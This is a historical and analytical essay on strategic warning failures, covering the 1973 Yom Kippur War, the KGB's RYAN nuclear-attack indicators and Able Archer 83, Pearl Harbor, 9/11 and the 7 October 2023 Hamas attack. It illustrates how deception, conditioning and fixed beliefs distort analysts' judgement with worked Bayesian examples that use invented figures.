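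Zeira's confidence also kept him from using available measures that might have revealed important information. Military intelligence was the only body in the government that evaluated the reports, so there was no independent assessment.

The commission held that Elazar should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of the week, and extensive mobilisation by the morning of 5 October at the latest, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. In effect, it was saying that precautions should require less evidence than a prediction of war. Mobilisation was hard for Elazar to recommend after May.

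The commission called for Elazar, Zeira and Shalev to leave their posts but found that Dayan had acted reasonably on the advice he received. It also praised the prime minister, Golda Meir, for ordering full mobilisation on the morning of the attack. Critics objected strongly to this treatment of the politicians, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Meir resigned in the upheaval that followed the report.

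Ben-Zvi disputes the emphasis on intentions. He argues that by the morning of 5 October nearly every leader except Zeira expected war, and that they responded weakly because they underestimated what the Arab armies could do. Dayan did argue on 6 October for limited, defensive measures, assuming that the regular army and air force could hold both fronts while the reserves assembled.

This is a useful correction, but Ben-Zvi's chronology is doubtful. He dates the decisive report from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to early on 5 October, whereas according to the commission, Zeira acted on fresh intelligence early on 6 October. The later date fits better with the hurried decisions that morning. If that date is right, the leaders were less certain on 5 October than Ben-Zvi suggests, and both kinds of misjudgement contributed to the delay.

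### Conditioning, deception and fixed belief

Repeated exercises, tricks and the conception all made the signs seem less alarming, but each affects the likelihood ratio differently. The figures below are invented.

Conditioning makes a warning sign less informative by making it more common in peacetime. Suppose an army masses at the border before 90 per cent of attacks but in only 5 per cent of peaceful autumns. Massing is then 18 times as likely before an attack, so an analyst who put the chance of attack at 2 per cent should raise it to about 27 per cent on seeing the army mass there. If the army starts holding exercises that bring it to the border in 90 per cent of peaceful autumns too, massing is equally likely either way, and the analyst is right to discount it and keep the estimate at 2 per cent.

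But exercises only accustom observers to the signs that appear in them. If a record ammunition stockpile appears before 60 per cent of attacks but in only 6 per cent of exercises, it has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the estimated probability of attack from 2 to about 17 per cent. By 1973, troops massing at the canal would have been useless as a warning sign, but an exercise that used more ammunition than any before it would still have been worth watching for.

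Deception can make an attack look like peace. Suppose that in 60 per cent of ordinary exercises an army announces that it is sending reservists home, but that an attacker who isn't trying to mislead anyone does so in only 5 per cent of attacks. The announcement is then one twelfth as likely in an attack as in an exercise, which makes it very reassuring. If an attacker would fake it 60 per cent of the time, it is equally likely in both cases and isn't evidence either way. So analysts should give little weight to any reassuring sign that an attacker could easily fake.

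A cover story also offers one explanation for many signs. An analyst who believes that the troops, bridges and ammunition are all there for an exercise will treat them as a single piece of evidence, as in the earlier example of the reservists and field hospitals.

An army's own officers can help deceive the enemy without knowing it. *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports testimony that at least 93 per cent of Egypt's officers did not know on 4 October that war was coming. If an agent had asked an officer at random, he would very probably have said, sincerely, that he was on an exercise. Practically all of them would have said the same if no attack had been planned. That answer was therefore about 0.93 times as likely with an attack coming as without one, which made it almost no evidence against an attack.

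A fixed belief determines which explanation the analyst accepts. For an analyst sure that Egypt needed more aircraft to attack, their absence had a ratio of zero, so no number of tanks or bridges could raise the estimate. Suppose the analyst had instead allowed a one-in-five chance that Egypt, if it attacked, would do so without them. The missing aircraft would then lower an initial estimate of 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, and signs from the last week with a combined ratio of 50 would raise it to about 53 per cent.

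A fixed belief can also make analysts count the same evidence twice. They may read an ambiguous movement as an exercise because they already think war is unlikely, and then treat the exercise as further evidence that it is. Their initial estimate of the chance of war should affect their final estimate, but not their judgment of how likely each sign would be before an attack.

The three reinforced one another. The May build-up had made an exercise a familiar explanation, Egypt encouraged that explanation, and the conception made an attack seem impossible. Grabo's chronology might have helped by recording how this exercise differed from earlier ones, but analysts would still have had to consider that Egypt might have a new plan.

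### Why analysts neglect deception

Grabo thought deception was the most unpredictable and potentially most damaging part of warning, and that historians and intelligence officers had studied it very little. She thought the main reason for this neglect was that few warning crises involve elaborate deception. Governments also keep their deception plans secret, sometimes long after the rest of an operation is public, and interest fades between wars because few countries practise large-scale deception in peacetime.

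Deception works best for those who have usually told the truth, because people soon stop believing a government that lies constantly. The sources and governments that analysts have good reason to trust are therefore the ones that can mislead them most.

She relied heavily on Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception. Whaley found that deceivers nearly always succeeded, even against people skilled in deception themselves, and that the same few tricks worked repeatedly. In the successful surprises he studied, the victim misjudged the place of the attack in 72 per cent of cases, the time in 66 per cent, the strength in 57 per cent and the style of fighting in 25 per cent. Because these figures exclude failed surprises, they don't measure how often deception fails.

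According to Grabo, the most common cover story in history is that the troops are on manoeuvres. Western intelligence had long expected the Soviet Union to use it, but it still partly worked in the summer of 1968. Moscow announced several exercises around Czechoslovakia, and Grabo says none of them was genuine.

Her advice to analysts begins with studying past cases, because people who know the common tricks have a better chance of recognising one. They should expect deception whenever a government has a great deal at stake and is moving its forces, and should be especially suspicious if it talks more gently as its army grows. They should also:

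- separate established facts, and reports from reliable sources with no reason to deceive, from the mass of doubtful material
- watch the military hardware, since an attacker must eventually use it
- urge commanders to keep forces ready enough that a surprise does less damage.

Watching military hardware would have helped in October 1973, but it would also have caused alarm that May. Grabo's rule for sorting sources has a gap, because an Egyptian officer who honestly believed he was on an exercise would have passed its test. She knew that deceivers often mislead their own people, so analysts applying her rule should ask how much a source could have known as well as whether he was honest.

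A country that keeps its forces ready does not need to see through the deception. Her example is Pearl Harbor, where routinely dispersing the American fleet could have saved it even if every assessment of Japan was wrong. But dispersing ships is much cheaper than calling up reservists, and Israel could not have stayed mobilised indefinitely.

### The Nicoll report

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had made similar mistakes about other countries. In 1951 it reviewed its assessments of communist intentions since January 1947. It judged that 33 had been right, or at least not yet wrong, and three wrong, including its forecast that China would not enter the Korean War. The committee was right most of the time but wrong about the event that mattered most, as with Grabo's daily reports that things were normal.

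In 1968 the committee thought a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia unlikely because it would damage Moscow's international standing. The Ministry of Defence later concluded that the military evidence alone would have suggested more than an exercise, but that a judgement about Soviet politics had weakened that interpretation.

In 1980 the government asked Douglas Nicoll, a former deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to study how well the committee had foreseen foreign aggression. His seven cases included the 1973 war and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, according to The Independent's *Douglas Nicoll*, an obituary. The historian Michael Goodman lists the six recurring errors in an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *The Joint Intelligence Committee*:

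- **Mirror-imaging**: expecting an adversary to act as Britain would in the same situation.
- **Transferred judgement**: expecting an aggressor to assess the military balance, and so its chances of victory, as Britain would.
- **Perseveration**: letting the first assessment shape later ones even when contrary evidence appears.
- **War as a deliberate act**: forgetting that countries do not simply slide into war, and that someone at some point decides to start one.
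- **Coverage**: struggling to assess places that have a low priority for collection.
- **Deception**: underestimating an adversary's efforts to confuse.

Nicoll borrowed the term "perseveration" from psychology, where it describes how hard it is to relearn a telephone number or name first learned wrongly. He found that the committee tended to make up its mind early in a crisis and then hold that estimate as a fixed belief, which it changed only for very strong military evidence, if at all.

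Israel in 1973 is a particularly good example of transferred judgement. Israeli leaders correctly expected to win a war and assumed that the prospect of defeat would deter Egypt. But Sadat wanted limited territorial gains that would help him politically, and he could get those without winning.

Nicoll studied only acts of aggression, but the same habits sometimes gave the right answer. For two decades the committee had correctly concluded, from its reading of Soviet interests and with little hard intelligence, that Moscow would not deliberately start a general war. Reasoning about what an adversary stands to lose is therefore worth doing, but relying on it is risky when troop movements do not fit that reasoning.

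The committee discussed the report on 4 March 1982 and declared itself "alert to the lessons to be learnt". It did not accept Nicoll's recommendation to employ more staff to examine potential threats. Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands on 2 April took the government by surprise. After an official review criticised the committee, it created a senior post for early warning.

### Did the spring alert prevent a war?

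The May mobilisation is usually counted as a false alarm, but the lack of an attack has several possible explanations that would have looked the same from Israel. Egypt may have been holding an exercise, as the Israeli analysts believed. It may have intended to attack and changed its mind when it saw Israel mobilise, or it may have postponed the attack for other reasons.

Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that Egypt intended to attack in May, and that mobilisation would have stopped 80 per cent of such attacks. When no attack came, Israel should have lowered its estimate only to about 26 per cent. Without the mobilisation, the absence of an attack would have been strong evidence that Egypt had never meant to attack then. Israeli analysts took it as proof that they had been right about the exercise, although the mobilisation had made it a poor test of their judgement.

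Ben-Zvi's account gives some reason to doubt that Israel's mobilisation in May prevented a war. He writes that the weapons Egypt received in the months before October, including Scud missiles in late August, finally convinced Sadat that his forces were as strong as they were going to be. If so, Sadat was probably less willing to attack in May, whatever Israel did. This suggests that the May warning was either false or too early, but it does not settle the matter, because leaders may describe a decision as more orderly than it was. Better evidence would be Egyptian orders for an attack in May and a record of when and why they were cancelled.

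An office that says its warning deterred an attack should be able to point to something the adversary did, such as withdrawing forces soon after noticing the response to the warning. Over many crises, analysts could also compare warnings that governments acted on with those they ignored. If acting on warnings often prevents attacks, attacks should follow ignored warnings more often. The comparison would be rough, since governments tend to act on the warnings they find most convincing, which may be those where the danger was greatest.

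## The KGB's list for detecting a nuclear attack

In 1973 Israeli analysts explained away the signs of a real attack because they thought an attack was impossible. Eight years later the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, suspected that the United States was planning a surprise nuclear strike and organised a worldwide search for signs of one. It called the project RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, launched it in May 1981 at a conference in Moscow, where he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, claimed that Washington was preparing for nuclear war.

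Senior Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941. They also knew that from late 1983 the United States would place Pershing II missiles in West Germany, close enough to destroy Soviet command centres with little notice. But Andropov was less certain in private. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, but added, "Maybe I am wrong".

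The public first learned about RYAN mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. The KGB had enlisted the East German Stasi to help, so the Stasi's files later provided a second source. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, contains 233 translated pages of these files.

### What officers abroad looked for

According to CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky, the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of*, Moscow sent its London station a telegram of instructions in February 1983, which Gordievsky smuggled out of the embassy in his pocket. The telegram set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find likely evacuation sites and shelters, estimate how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the heads of churches and banks, the people who would make nuclear decisions, and the places where they would make them.

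The fullest surviving list is the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), a catalogue that it shared with the Stasi. The compilers worked down from broad tasks, such as detecting a political decision to attack, to signs that an observer could see. These included:

- many official cars in the White House car park
- ministry staff working in the evenings, on Sundays and on holidays
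- officials all leaving a reception or ball unexpectedly at the same time
- former presidents arriving in Washington
- campaigns for blood donors, especially in suburbs and the countryside
- large museums closing, "maybe under the pretext of repair work"
- the mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of the meat.

There were also many military items, such as crews moving nuclear bombs from storage to aircraft that were not normally on alert.

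The usual count of 292 indicators comes from the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986). The East Germans claimed to be watching for 226 of them, or 77 per cent, to varying degrees, but this figure doesn't show how many they had seen. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the KGB and its allies did not settle the final list until 1986. In October 1983 the KGB still had seven binders of possible indicators.

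Headquarters turned incoming reports into monthly digests, and Schaefer and colleagues include twenty of them, from August 1986 to April 1989. In July 1984 the KGB created a new division to monitor the signs around the clock. The division had 300 posts but had filled only 50, and it struggled to find qualified staff.

Gordievsky also reported that the Soviet defence ministry had a large computer model of the "correlation of forces", or overall balance of power. The modellers gave numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors. The model measured relative strength, not signs of a coming attack like those in the catalogue, and a country can be at a disadvantage for decades without being attacked. The KGB wanted computers for RYAN as well, because its officers could not process so much information quickly by hand. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence,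 noted that Soviet plans for computers were not always carried out.

### How the list could create alarm

The compilers tested only one hypothesis, that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, although Andropov himself had described a plausible alternative in 1981. Mielke repeatedly asked the KGB to consider that a war might grow out of a crisis in central Europe, but the Soviets ignored him.

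Even evidence against the hypothesis could be interpreted as support for it. The KGB and the Stasi had good agents at NATO headquarters and knew that NATO had designed its crisis procedures to warn of an attack by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. But they concluded that NATO could use the same procedures to launch its own attack.

The hypothesis was also hard to test with a list. About a third of American strategic nuclear forces were always on alert, and the rest could be ready at short notice, so a president could have ordered a strike without signs such as full car parks or the slaughter of cattle. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of three contributors to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, thinks the compilers may have drawn on the lessons of 1941. They also based some items on the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war. Nate Jones, another contributor, is more favourable. He thinks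 the full catalogue looks more rational than the short version that Gordievsky published, and points out that the KGB had found the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. Both can be right, since the list could help the KGB learn how the American government planned to survive a war even if it could not show when one would start.

Few of the items came with a baseline. The KGB catalogue lists more cars than usual near government buildings as a sign, but doesn't give a usual number. The signs also fitted many other crises. President Reagan and his advisers had reason to work late and cancel engagements in October 1983, when they were preparing to invade the Caribbean island of Grenada. Office activity can still be a useful sign. According to American army training material, an observer might have deduced the start of the 1991 Gulf War from a rise in pizza deliveries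 to the Pentagon, though the rise would have shown only that something was happening.

The compilers made some allowance for routine activity by telling observers to look for unusual work at NATO's military headquarters only when it was not part of a large staff exercise. But elsewhere they listed large exercises as a sign of attack and warned that NATO might use an exercise as a pretext for keeping troops ready. An observer could therefore treat the same exercise as a reason to dismiss the signs or to report them.

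RYAN may have caused some of the signs it was meant to detect. The catalogue includes closer surveillance of Soviet citizens, expulsions of Soviet staff and tighter security around government buildings. If more KGB officers watched ministries at night, Western security services would probably have responded in these ways.

Officers abroad had little reason to resist the assignment. Gordievsky recalled that they had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it". Sending a false alarm was only doing as Moscow asked, and an officer who sent nothing might look lazy. Wolf later called the work a burdensome waste of time, but he built an elaborate East German version of it.

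Pressure to find something makes an officer's reports less informative. Suppose KGB officers are watching for late work in ministries, and an officer who is free to report nothing sends an alarming report in 60 per cent of months before an attack and 10 per cent of ordinary months. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If an officer under pressure sends one in 95 per cent of months before an attack and 80 per cent of ordinary months, the ratio is only about 1.2.

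Suppose headquarters puts the chance of an attack at one in a thousand, and then all five stations send alarming reports in the same month. If headquarters treats the reports as honest and independent, it will raise its estimate to about 89 per cent. If it allows for the pressure on officers, the estimate should rise only to about 0.2 per cent, because that pressure would lead all five stations to send such reports in roughly one ordinary month in three.

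Headquarters seems to have lacked the tools to make this correction. The files contain no ranking or numerical weights for the indicators, and no threshold at which a set of them would signal an attack. Many items also overlapped. The compilers listed bans on military leave twice, and late work in ministries separately for Washington and for the other NATO capitals, although one crisis could cause all of these. Gordievsky described what followed as a vicious circle, in which Moscow became alarmed by the reports it had requested and "demanded more".

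His account is the main evidence for this last step, and other evidence complicates it. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, said that RYAN amounted to regular reports that no country was about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. The digest that covered NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1987 correctly described it as a simulation.

*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that Lev Shapkin, a KGB deputy director, worried about "the problem of not getting deceived". Wolf added that the services had to keep assessing whether events amounted to a crisis.

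### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was a yearly NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, at the end of a larger series of exercises called Autumn Forge, during which the United States flew about 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence. In the exercise's scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

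Jones points out that the exercise matched several items in the RYAN catalogue, including large transatlantic troop flights, the distribution of protective clothing and changes in military communications. But the catalogue dates from 1984, so it does not show what officers were looking for in November 1983. The compilers could have added some items because of the exercise.

Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its stations in western Europe, reporting an alert at American bases. There was no such alert. He recalled that the telegrams gave several possible explanations, including that the countdown to a nuclear first strike had begun.

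### How close did it come to war?

Popular accounts often treat the exercise as a near disaster. The Nuclear Museum, for example, writes that it "almost prompted nuclear war". The most important official support for serious concern is a report completed in February 1990 by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that advises the White House.

Leonard Perroots prompted the inquiry by raising the matter in January 1989, as he retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. During Able Archer 83 he had run intelligence for American air forces in Europe. He had seen Warsaw Pact forces raise their alert and had instructed that American forces not raise theirs to match. His restraint may have mattered, because higher readiness among American forces in Europe was the kind of sign the KGB was looking for.

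The board wrote that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It thought that Soviet military leaders might have been seriously concerned that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and it called RYAN a major factor in how they saw the exercise. But it conceded that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. American intelligence agencies, however, had judged in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war.

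Miles goes further than the 1984 estimate, arguing from East European archives and interviews with former Soviet officials that nobody in power took the exercise for an attack or considered striking first. The main evidence can be read in two ways:

| Evidence | Reading that supports a war scare | Miles's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Higher alert at Soviet air bases in East Germany and Poland, and at some missile sites | Soviet commanders feared an attack under cover of the exercise | The alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use |
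| The telegrams of 8 or 9 November | Moscow thought a countdown might have begun | No copy has turned up, and Gordievsky may have misread a report of rumours |
| Politburo meetings on 15 and 24 November | Andropov, by then Soviet leader, was ill and could have handled a crisis from his sickbed | The meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters, and his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits |
| RYAN itself | It fed alarming reports to nervous leaders | It was still a research project whose results nobody trusted |

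The Warsaw Pact also had better sources than RYAN. East German military intelligence knew the exercise's scenario in advance, and a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet forces listened to the signals NATO used to test its nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to launch. Washington had kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal.

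Miles has the stronger case on whether Soviet leaders came close to ordering a first strike, because there is no sign of the high-level meetings such a decision would have required. His case is weaker on whether anyone lower down was frightened, because many of his witnesses spoke years later and had reasons to make their side look calm, and the KGB's archives remain closed. The board's cautious wording is compatible with some commanders being worried while the Politburo was not.

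Even if RYAN was unfinished, as he argues, officers could already have been collecting signs that Moscow had no agreed way to weigh, because headquarters had sent instructions to some stations nine months before the exercise. An unfinished list is more likely to produce a false alarm, though leaders are also less likely to act on it. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, similarly argues that RYAN was not operational during the exercise and concludes that there was no nuclear crisis. That conclusion does not follow, because Soviet military intelligence could have raised an alarm without RYAN.

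### The Western counterpart

Western agencies had a similar programme, the Warsaw Pact Early Warning Indicator Project. Schaefer and colleagues cite a partly declassified CIA memorandum about it, dated 1 February 1985, from the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. The CIA was working with the Defense Intelligence Agency, and presumably with allied services, on a list of signs for its station chiefs abroad to monitor, including some from the defence industry. Censors withheld nearly all of the memorandum's 58 pages.

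Public sources do not show which indicators the KGB project used, how its staff weighed them, or whether they ever raised a false alarm. The Soviet Union did not attack, but that would also be true if the list had been useless or if nobody had consulted it. Asking stations abroad to look for signs of war could have put pressure on officers to find some, depending on how headquarters treated those who reported nothing.

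The Western project may have had an easier task than RYAN if it was mainly looking for preparations for a ground war. The Warsaw Pact would have had to mobilise and supply large armies before invading western Europe, and those steps are harder to hide than an order to launch missiles. A fair comparison would need routine reports from quiet months, and historians can read some of these for RYAN but not for the Western project.

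## Threats the lists did not contain

The KGB and the Western agencies listed signs of a kind of war that both sides had been planning for decades. Signs of a new kind of attack are harder to list. Grabo drew her indicators from logic, an adversary's doctrine and habits, and its behaviour in recent crises. If the adversary has never used a method, analysts can learn little about it from the adversary's habits and past crises, and logic helps only if they have already thought of the method.

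The enemy is usually familiar, however. Betts, quoted in the CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training guide for analysts, wrote that all major sudden attacks in the twentieth century came after prolonged tension, when the victim's leaders recognised that war was possible. Japan in 1941, al-Qaeda in 2001 and Hamas in 2023 were all known enemies of the countries they surprised, which misjudged where they would strike, how, or on what scale.

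### Four different failures

People often blame such surprises on a failure of imagination, but the phrase covers several mistakes that need different remedies.

| What went wrong | Evidence that would show it | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody imagined the attack | No paper, exercise or testimony from before the attack describes it | A wider range of people thinking about what an enemy might do |
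| Someone imagined it, but nobody wrote indicators for it | The idea appears in papers without the steps it would require | Working out those steps |
| Indicators existed, but nobody collected against them | Collectors had no instructions to look for the items on the list | Instructions, and people to carry them out |
| Collectors saw signs, but analysts filed them under another scenario | Reports of the signs exist with a different explanation attached | Asking how well the signs fitted each explanation |

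The claim that nobody imagined an attack is hard to prove and seldom true, because governments employ so many people that one of them has usually thought of it. It matters more whether the idea reached someone who could direct intelligence collection or change a defence. More than one of these failures can precede the same attack.

### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. The US Navy had rehearsed almost exactly this attack in a 1932 exercise, when about 150 carrier aircraft "attacked" the fleet there shortly before dawn on a Sunday. The umpires at first declared the raid a total success, and *The New York Times* reported it. According to the CIA guide, American commanders failed to absorb the lesson, while Japanese planners appear to have studied the exercise closely.

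Many American commanders did not believe the Japanese navy could carry out such a complex strike so far from home, a view the guide attributes partly to racist stereotypes. By the end of November 1941, peace talks had stalled and Washington expected Japan to attack, most likely in Southeast Asia.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gives the classic explanation of the surprise. It distinguishes signals, which are clues to a particular danger, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading clues around them. In her view, American officials had many signals but could not pick them out in advance. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, quotes her remark that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

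One such signal was a message from Tokyo in September 1941, which American codebreakers later read. It asked the Japanese consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay within Pearl Harbor. Japan was also gathering information about ships in other ports, so analysts could reasonably treat the request as ordinary espionage, though it looks damning now. Under Bayes' rule, such noise weakens a clue because it makes the clue more likely to appear even when no attack is planned. If Tokyo would have sent such a request before 90 per cent of attacks, and in 30 per cent of cases when it planned none, the request has a likelihood ratio of 3. An analyst who put the chance of a raid on Hawaii at 1 per cent should then have raised it only to about 3 per cent.

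The main objection to Wohlstetter is that the Americans had too few good signals. The Israeli scholar Ariel Levite made this case in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, codebreakers learned of the Japanese plan from naval messages. The historian David Kahn also pointed out that no intercepted message had mentioned a raid on Pearl Harbor. In 1941 the Americans were reading Japan's diplomatic messages but very little of its main naval code, and Tokyo had not told its diplomats about the raid.

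The objection is persuasive about direct evidence, but the comparison with Midway is not quite fair because the two countries were already at war by then. Analysts expected an attack and had to find out only where and when it would come. A shortage of signals also does not explain why the fleet at Pearl Harbor was so exposed when Washington expected war within days. The two explanations call for different reforms, since a government with too much noise needs better analysis and one with too few signals needs better collection.

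Americans had imagined a raid on Pearl Harbor, but they took the few signs of it as evidence of espionage or a coming war in Southeast Asia. Because they had poor coverage of the Japanese navy, they had little intelligence that could have corrected this mistake. They may also have missed that Japan had adapted its torpedoes to run in the harbour's shallow water.

### 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, killing nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission found that people inside and outside the American government had already thought of using aircraft as weapons:

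- In 1995 an accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters.
- In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington.
- Military planners proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would crash into the Pentagon, then dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, war in Korea.
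- In August 1999 intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, named a "suicide hijacking operation" among their main scenarios.

The FAA analysts thought a suicide hijacking was unlikely because it would give al-Qaeda no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. They assumed that al-Qaeda had the same goals as earlier hijackers.

The commissioners interviewed leading warning practitioners and found that almost all versions of their methods had at least four steps in common:

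1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Where feasible, collect intelligence on those indicators.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least ones that would trigger an earlier warning.

The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the agencies had regularly applied their methods for detecting and warning of surprise attack to al-Qaeda, except to its efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried".

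The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had taken over responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks, but its thirty to forty analysts worked mostly on collection. The centre never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The commissioners believed that if analysts had considered the problem from al-Qaeda's side, they would soon have noticed that the main difficulty was finding a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet. Hijackers who want hostages can leave the crew at the controls, so an analyst could have worked out, without any precedent, that lessons on large jets are a much better sign of a suicide attack than of an ordinary hijacking.

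Nobody had listed flight training by suspected terrorists as a warning sign, so nobody had asked collectors to look for it. Relevant reports still arrived. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's director received a briefing on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on warning.

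An analyst who had never connected flying lessons with an attack had no reason to think one more likely after a report of this kind. A list could have supplied that connection. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a report would arrive in 60 per cent of the summers before a suicide hijacking and in 10 per cent of other summers. An analyst who knew this and had put the chance of a hijacking at 1 per cent should have raised it to about 6 per cent after one report, and to about 27 per cent after a second, independent one.

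The commissioners chose this indicator in hindsight. In 2001 it would have been one of many, alongside signs of truck bombs, attacks on ships and bombs on airliners. Clarke told them that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports. Even if the method was "not really tried," it might not have worked. Al-Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not enter the United States, and it might have replaced Moussaoui or anyone else the FBI caught.

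Agencies applied the method in only one area, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and this may have narrowed their view. The head of analysis at the Counterterrorist Center until 1999 thought that alarms about a catastrophic threat related only to attacks with such weapons, and he played down even that danger. An official who associated mass casualties with these weapons had less reason to look for them in a hijacking.

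The main failure was therefore that agencies lacked indicators for an attack several people had imagined, and as a result they collected too little intelligence about it. Grabo described the same sequence in January 2002. She wrote that agencies did not adequately perceive emerging threats, particularly unlikely ones that could be very dangerous, and so collected too little about them.

Nobody seems to have imagined the scale of the September 11 attacks. A week before them, Richard Clarke sent the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, a note asking her to imagine the day after an attack that had killed "hundreds" of Americans.

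### 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, invaded southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 200 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained the invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", more than a year earlier. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, an Israeli news report on evidence given to a military review, intelligence officers found a conceptual version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022.

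Accounts of the plan's early history differ. According to the German broadcaster DW, a military investigation found that Israeli military intelligence was unaware of the plan in May 2021, when Hamas considered carrying it out. Both accounts could be true if few people knew about the 2018 version. Ynet reports that some senior officers who studied the plan in the year before the war did not know its core was already five years old. Its sources thought commanders might have asked for more troops on the border if they had known this.

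Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described forces Hamas hoped to build. Only two or three relatively junior members of military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry it out. One of them, Sergeant "V", wrote to senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack that it was "no longer a plan only on paper", because Hamas had practised it. A lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings by saying, "It sounds imaginary to me" (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*).

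Hamas's plan was much larger than any attack Israel had based its defences on. The most extreme scenario of Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza border, had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. DW reports that Hamas had more than 60 attack routes, and the British radio station LBC reports that Southern Command later estimated up to 5,600 attackers in three waves. A command document from November 2022 devoted one of its roughly 60 pages to a large above-ground assault, which it described as a "raid". The General Staff had begun to call Hamas a "terror army", but a senior officer told Ynet that the military still planned as if it faced a terrorist organisation.

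Israeli officers also had a reasonable argument for doubting that Hamas would carry out the plan: they thought it would bring disaster on the group. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who wrote the plan, opposed carrying it out for the same reason. He expected Israel to destroy much of Gaza and bring Hamas down. The leaders who made the decision disagreed with him, and he lost his post after quarrelling with the group's leadership.

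The first signs on the last night came at about 9 p.m., some nine and a half hours before the attack. *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, from the American Jewish news agency JNS, reports that Hamas members were going into tunnels and preparing rockets for launch, and that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had been switched on in Gaza. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officials received at least five warning signs and found a plausible explanation for each, mainly that something similar had happened before. Similar events had conditioned them to discount the signs, as in 1973.

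The SIM cards are the best documented of these signs. Michigan Public (2025), reporting on an inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, gives the number activated as 45. Agents dismissed them because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time a year earlier. But a sign that has occurred before without an attack can still be useful evidence if it is rare. If such activations happened on four ordinary nights a year and before 80 per cent of attacks, they would be about 73 times as likely on the night before an attack as on another night. An analyst who had put the chance of an attack the next morning at one in a thousand should then have raised it to about 7 per cent, which would justify waking the border garrison but not calling up the reserves.

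Earlier activity may also have been a poor baseline. Later investigations indicated that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice, around holidays in 2022 and 2023, and that Israeli intelligence did not notice. If some of the earlier signs were preparations for an attack that Hamas called off, analysts were wrong to conclude from them that such signs were harmless.

At 4.30 a.m. the Shin Bet's chief briefed his deputies, and the service sent a team south to prepare for a possible infiltration. The officials recognised a threat, but they expected a small raid and prepared for one.

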